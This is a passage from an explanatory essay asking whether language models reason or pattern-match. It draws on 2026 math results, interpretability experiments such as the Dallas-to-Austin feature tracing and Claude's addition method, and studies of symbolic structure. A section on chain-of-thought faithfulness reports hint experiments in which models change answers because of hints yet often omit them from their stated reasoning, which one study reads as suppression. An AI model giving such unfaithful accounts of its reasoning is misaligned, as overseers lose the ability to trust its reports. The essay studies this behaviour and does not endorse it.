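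The answers alone do not show how the models found them. Frank (2026) points out in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that people supplied both the problems and the history of work on them. The MAA notes that the model used known ideas on the unit distance problem. It thinks the model contributed by assuming that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until one worked. It also thinks this would have made a graduate student famous.

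The model's chain of thought gives some idea of how it searched. In *Mechanical Intelligence and Creative Intelligence*, Aschieri quotes the mathematician Shankar, who saw the model run quickly through ideas from many fields and then, once it reached the crucial one, work methodically towards the proof. Aschieri calls this mechanical intelligence, a mixture of brute force and very broad knowledge.

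That description is compatible with reasoning. The crucial idea may have come from a learned association, as often happens with people, but turning it into a valid proof takes steps that fit this particular problem. The Jacobian result is less informative, because a counterexample is only a set of formulas and need not show how it was found.

### Whether such success settles the question

Some philosophers would say that it does. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved as a language speaker must, we could attribute knowledge of the language to it "with as much right as to a human speaker", whatever its mechanism. By the same standard, a machine that proves new theorems reasons as much as a mathematician does. In *Solving maths won't solve intelligence*, Kucharski describes start-ups that go further and claim that a machine that masters mathematical reasoning can master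 intelligence. He rejects this claim.

Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers called the unit distance result a milestone. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) adds that models can find difficult proofs as well as counterexamples. In August he doubted that they were better than all people at every aspect of mathematics, because, given their speed, they would then have produced a flood of results. He expected this assessment to become outdated quickly, and it may have. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 300 results in early October, and that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a formal version of 17 million lines. A computer can check every step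 of a formal proof, which establishes that the theorem is true but not how anyone found the proof.

These results make it harder to maintain the sceptical case in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (December 2025). According to that paper, models produce plausible hypotheses from learned associations but don't test them, so they imitate only the first half of scientific reasoning. For the unit distance problem, the model also supplied the justification, which outside mathematicians found correct.

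Melanie Mitchell, who ran the letter-string experiments with Lewis, has a different objection. According to an article on the website of NEPC, an education policy centre, she argued in earlier essays that models may develop huge "bags of heuristics", or problem-solving shortcuts, instead of efficient mental models to reason with. In her 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, she adds that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI systems.

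In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" with non-human mechanisms and argues that we lack adequate ways to measure it. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. The interview also discusses Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious movements by people who knew the answer. Hans failed when nobody in view knew it.

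An open problem is a good control for that kind of cue, since nobody knows the answer. Mitchell's point about uneven skills still stands. A person who can prove a major theorem can probably solve simple puzzles, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the original riddles and failed most of the easier altered versions. A new proof is strong evidence that a model reasoned about that problem, but much weaker evidence that it will reason about the next one. Mitchell's suggestion about heuristics is harder to test with answers, because a large enough collection of shortcuts could give the same answers as a general method on any given set of questions. Telling the two apart requires studying the model's internal computation.

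## Evidence from inside the model

A researcher with access to a model can record every number it computes, but there are billions of them, all unlabeled. Researchers use probing, intervention and feature tracing to find out which ones matter for an answer.

### Reading, changing and tracing activations

Suppose a model correctly names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. It may have worked out that the state is Texas and then recalled that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it may have gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", because the two names often appear together.

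Ye and colleagues and Hsu and colleagues trained probes, which are simple programs that read activations. A probe could check whether the activations contain "Texas", but they might contain it whether the model reasons or matches patterns, since "Texas" is also associated with "Dallas".

Two hypothetical models each have only two activations, d and t. In both, d is 1 if the city is Dallas and 0 if it is Oakland, and t is 1 if the state is Texas and 0 if it is California. One model uses only d to produce its answer, and the other uses only t. They will give the same answers, and a probe that reads t will be right every time for both. A researcher can distinguish them with an intervention that sets t to 0 and leaves d at 1. The model that uses t will switch to Sacramento, while the other will still answer Austin.

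McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit of probing in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to reconstruct a sentence from the activations that a language model computes at the final period. The network made no mistakes on simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet" with any of seven language models. The activations at the period therefore contain the whole of such a sentence. This doesn't show that the language models use that information, so the researchers went on to do interventions.

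Researchers can intervene by setting activations to zero (ablation) or replacing them with activations from another text (patching).

Researchers can use feature tracing without first guessing what to look for. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for part of the model. The replacement has 30 million features, each of which is active on few texts and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened which others, through to the output. The resulting diagram describes the replacement, which may work differently from Claude, so they tested it by intervening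 in Claude itself.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". In their diagram, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The diagram also includes a shortcut that works alongside these two steps.

The researchers then changed groups of features and recorded what Claude wrote. They obtained the California features by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt.

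| Change to the activations | Claude's continuation |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| "Dallas" features suppressed | Capitals of other states |
| "Say a capital" features suppressed | Words that are not capitals |
| "Texas" features replaced with "California" features | Sacramento |

The last row matters most because the answer matched the state that the researchers had inserted, even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Claude can therefore use the state as an intermediate step. Swapping in places that are not US states also worked, though some needed a stronger change.

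The result doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas, because a strong enough insertion could overpower the shortcut even if the shortcut normally contributes a lot. Both steps are also recalled facts, but the process is more than recall because the second step works on whatever state the first one supplies.

Another experiment separately changed the operation and the word it applied to. Claude completed a sentence about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. The same features thus worked on prompts with hardly any words in common, although the synonym features had to be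 several times stronger than normal.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are among the successes. Even in those, they explain only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model reproduces Claude imperfectly, and it takes as given the attention patterns that determine how information moves between words. The Dallas experiment therefore shows that a language model can take two steps internally, but not how often Claude does so.

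### Addition by estimate and last digit

The same tools showed that Claude added 36 and 59 in an unusual way, using two routes at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other used a memorised table of single digits, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

A model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten. If the estimate had been 89 instead of 92, for example, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85 rather than 95.

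When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) had already described arithmetic in language models as "a bag of heuristics", the phrase Mitchell also uses. One neuron in that study fits two narrow rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for the digit pattern 005. It favours the outputs "5", "05" and "005", but also unrelated numbers such as 948 and 891. A neuron like this can't do arithmetic alone, so a correct answer would have to come from many such rules favouring the same number together.

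A narrow rule can still be useful in many contexts. Claude's feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in a list of academic references, just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Nothing in the reference looks like an addition problem, so Claude had to connect the volume number with the publication year before using the table.

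### Symbols in a network of numbers

Other researchers have found mechanisms that look much more like general rules. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B continues a pattern. For example, a prompt might contain "sun cup sun" and "pen hat pen", followed by "fox lid". Each complete group has the form ABA, so the next word should be "fox". They found that the model does this in three stages, each carried out by attention heads, the components that move information between words.

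| Part of the model | Heads | What they would do in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Symbol abstraction heads | Represent "fox" as A and "lid" as B |
| Middle layers | Symbolic induction heads | Predict that A comes next |
| Late layers | Retrieval heads | Find the word that A stands for, "fox" |

The middle stage deals only with A and B, so it would work just as well with words the model had never seen in such a pattern. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers found three heads in the first layer of another model that behaved like symbol abstraction heads. They patched activations between prompts with different patterns to check that the heads represented a word's place in the pattern and not just the word.

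McCoy and colleagues looked for symbolic structure in more complicated inputs. Adding the lists of numbers that represent the words would give the same total for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Long before modern language models, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed one solution, which gives each role in the sentence its own list. Multiplying every number in a word's list by every number in its role's list gives a grid, and the sum of the grids for all the words represents the sentence.

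For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0), and the object role (0, 1). The table leaves out the verb, which is the same in both sentences.

| Sentence | Sum of the words | Sum of the grids |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (4, 3) | (1, 3), (2, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (4, 3) | (3, 1), (1, 2) |

In general, the representation is

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the list for a word or other element, rᵢ is the list for its role, and ⊗ is the multiplication that produces a grid. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit a particular network.

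McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and English grammar. They then replaced the model's activations for each problem with the formula's output. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its usual level on every task.

The researchers also edited single parts of the representation. With the input −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the part for 3 and added the part for 8, and the model answered −34 instead of −14. In a sentence about economists and polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists. Across 31 types of edit, the model's answer fitted the edited problem 90.3% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than the probe at the period, because GPT-OSS itself had to use the structure to produce these answers.

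A model could store "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as unrelated items. To test this, McCoy and colleagues left some combinations out when fitting the formula and checked whether it could predict them. The formula predicted them clearly better than the baseline did on every task except arithmetic. That exception may be noise, but it is also consistent with arithmetic being less systematic than the other tasks.

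McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are approximately symbolic because the edits usually, but not always, worked. In Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares symbolic structure in language models to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a picture only from a distance.

The findings also bear on the old argument over whether human minds use symbols. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note that some of the best evidence for symbols was people's ability to combine ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly. They argue that modern networks have similar abilities. If these networks also contain approximate symbols, as McCoy and colleagues found, their success is not evidence that symbols are unnecessary.

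### Between a rule and a heap of associations

The symbolic findings are compatible with the findings about addition. McCoy and colleagues describe how a model represents a problem, but not how it produces or uses that representation. GPT-OSS could represent −2 + 3 × −4 in an orderly way and still calculate the answer with a rough estimate and a table of digits.

Whether that calculation is reasoning depends on how the rules combine. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, but a table for adding last digits needs only 100 entries. A child who adds on paper uses the same memorised table. The child's method is more general because carrying works for numbers of any length, while Claude's method works only when its estimate is within about five of the right answer.

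Under the working definition, looking up an entry in the table is pattern matching, because each entry is a learned association. Combining the entry with an estimate is closer to reasoning, because the same steps work for many pairs of numbers and even for journal volumes. A large set of narrow rules can therefore fall between pattern matching and reasoning, and it is closer to reasoning the more its rules still work when the content changes. An obvious test would be to try the same rules on longer numbers.

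Symbolic representations don't guarantee such generality either. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new position. For instance, a network trained on sentences that use "hedgehog" only as a subject may make mistakes when the word is an object. They suggest that networks may develop orderly representations only for combinations that appeared in training. That would resemble pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it, which works only within the coverage of the training data.

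Studdiford and Lupyan compared abstract and content-sensitive mechanisms in Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers to their everyday problems were most like people's. They replaced each attention head's activations with those from a slightly different problem. Some of these problems changed the relation, such as "north" to "south", and others changed only the content, such as a painting to a mountain. Some heads mattered more for the relation and others for the content, so the model contained both kinds of information.

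Studdiford and Lupyan then ablated heads of each kind. Removing the content-sensitive heads quickly made the model's answers less like people's, while removing the abstract heads had a smaller effect than removing heads at random. They conclude that pattern matching is what makes the models' answers human-like.

This explains the errors that people and models share well, but a model can resemble people without being right, and Gemma was less accurate than people. The difference between the two kinds of head was statistically weaker for accuracy. The content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, so removing them may cut off information that the abstract heads depend on. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which were more accurate and less like people, may work differently.

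### Whether the written steps can be trusted

A chain of thought seems easier to examine than the model's internal process because anyone can read it. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Claude's account of carrying the 1 came after the answer, but chains of thought written before the answer can be unfaithful too.

The usual test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert prefers option B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that models trained to reason still mention such cues significantly more often than other models.

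*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. Models acknowledged a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time and consistency hints 35.5% of the time.

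These percentages also depend on how the chains are judged. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same answers. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the choice of method can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 39.7% and 89.9%.

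A simple keyword search found signs that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the working. A keyword can also appear because a model noticed the hint, even if it never admitted following it.

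Hint tests measure what a chain of thought leaves out, but not whether the steps it contains affect the answer. Researchers have to change or remove the steps to find that out. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' solutions to mathematics problems had minimal effect on the answer. It also mentions a 2024 result in which models benefited from writing meaningless dots in place of readable steps.

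A step can have little effect on the answer and still be meaningful. For example, someone who double-checks a correct calculation could skip the check and get the same answer. The same figures imply that 40% to 70% of the steps did noticeably affect the answer. The small models that Puduppully and colleagues studied also depended on their written steps for long problems.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on the Mystery Blocksworld studies, is more sceptical in the Quanta essay. He thinks that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, the steps a model writes out help it in the way that mumbling can jog a person's memory, whatever the words mean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees and says that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would.

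Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute by reading the models' chains of thought, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish them in raw form. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A finished proof is easier to judge, because readers can check that each step follows from the last even if the model found the idea in some other way.

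### Where the definition still matters

Internal evidence can distinguish between two models that have the same score gap, one because it takes shortcuts and the other even though it reasons. If researchers changed an intermediate result inside each model, the reasoning model's answers should change to match, as Claude's did when researchers replaced Texas with California. Block's lookup machine would have no intermediate result to change.

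The method works best when researchers know which intermediate step to look for and can inspect the model's internals. Most of the detailed results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3 70B, GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma 4 12B, which are much weaker than the systems that proved major theorems in 2026. The stronger systems may use similar mechanisms, but nobody has traced a long proof with this method.

Even researchers who fully understood a model's mechanism could disagree about whether to call it reasoning. Claude, for example, adds 36 and 59 with an estimate and a table. Someone who requires a procedure that works for numbers of any length will not call this reasoning, but someone who requires only steps that work on new numbers of the same size may. Linzen, also quoted in the Quanta essay, cares more about whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning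 or not".
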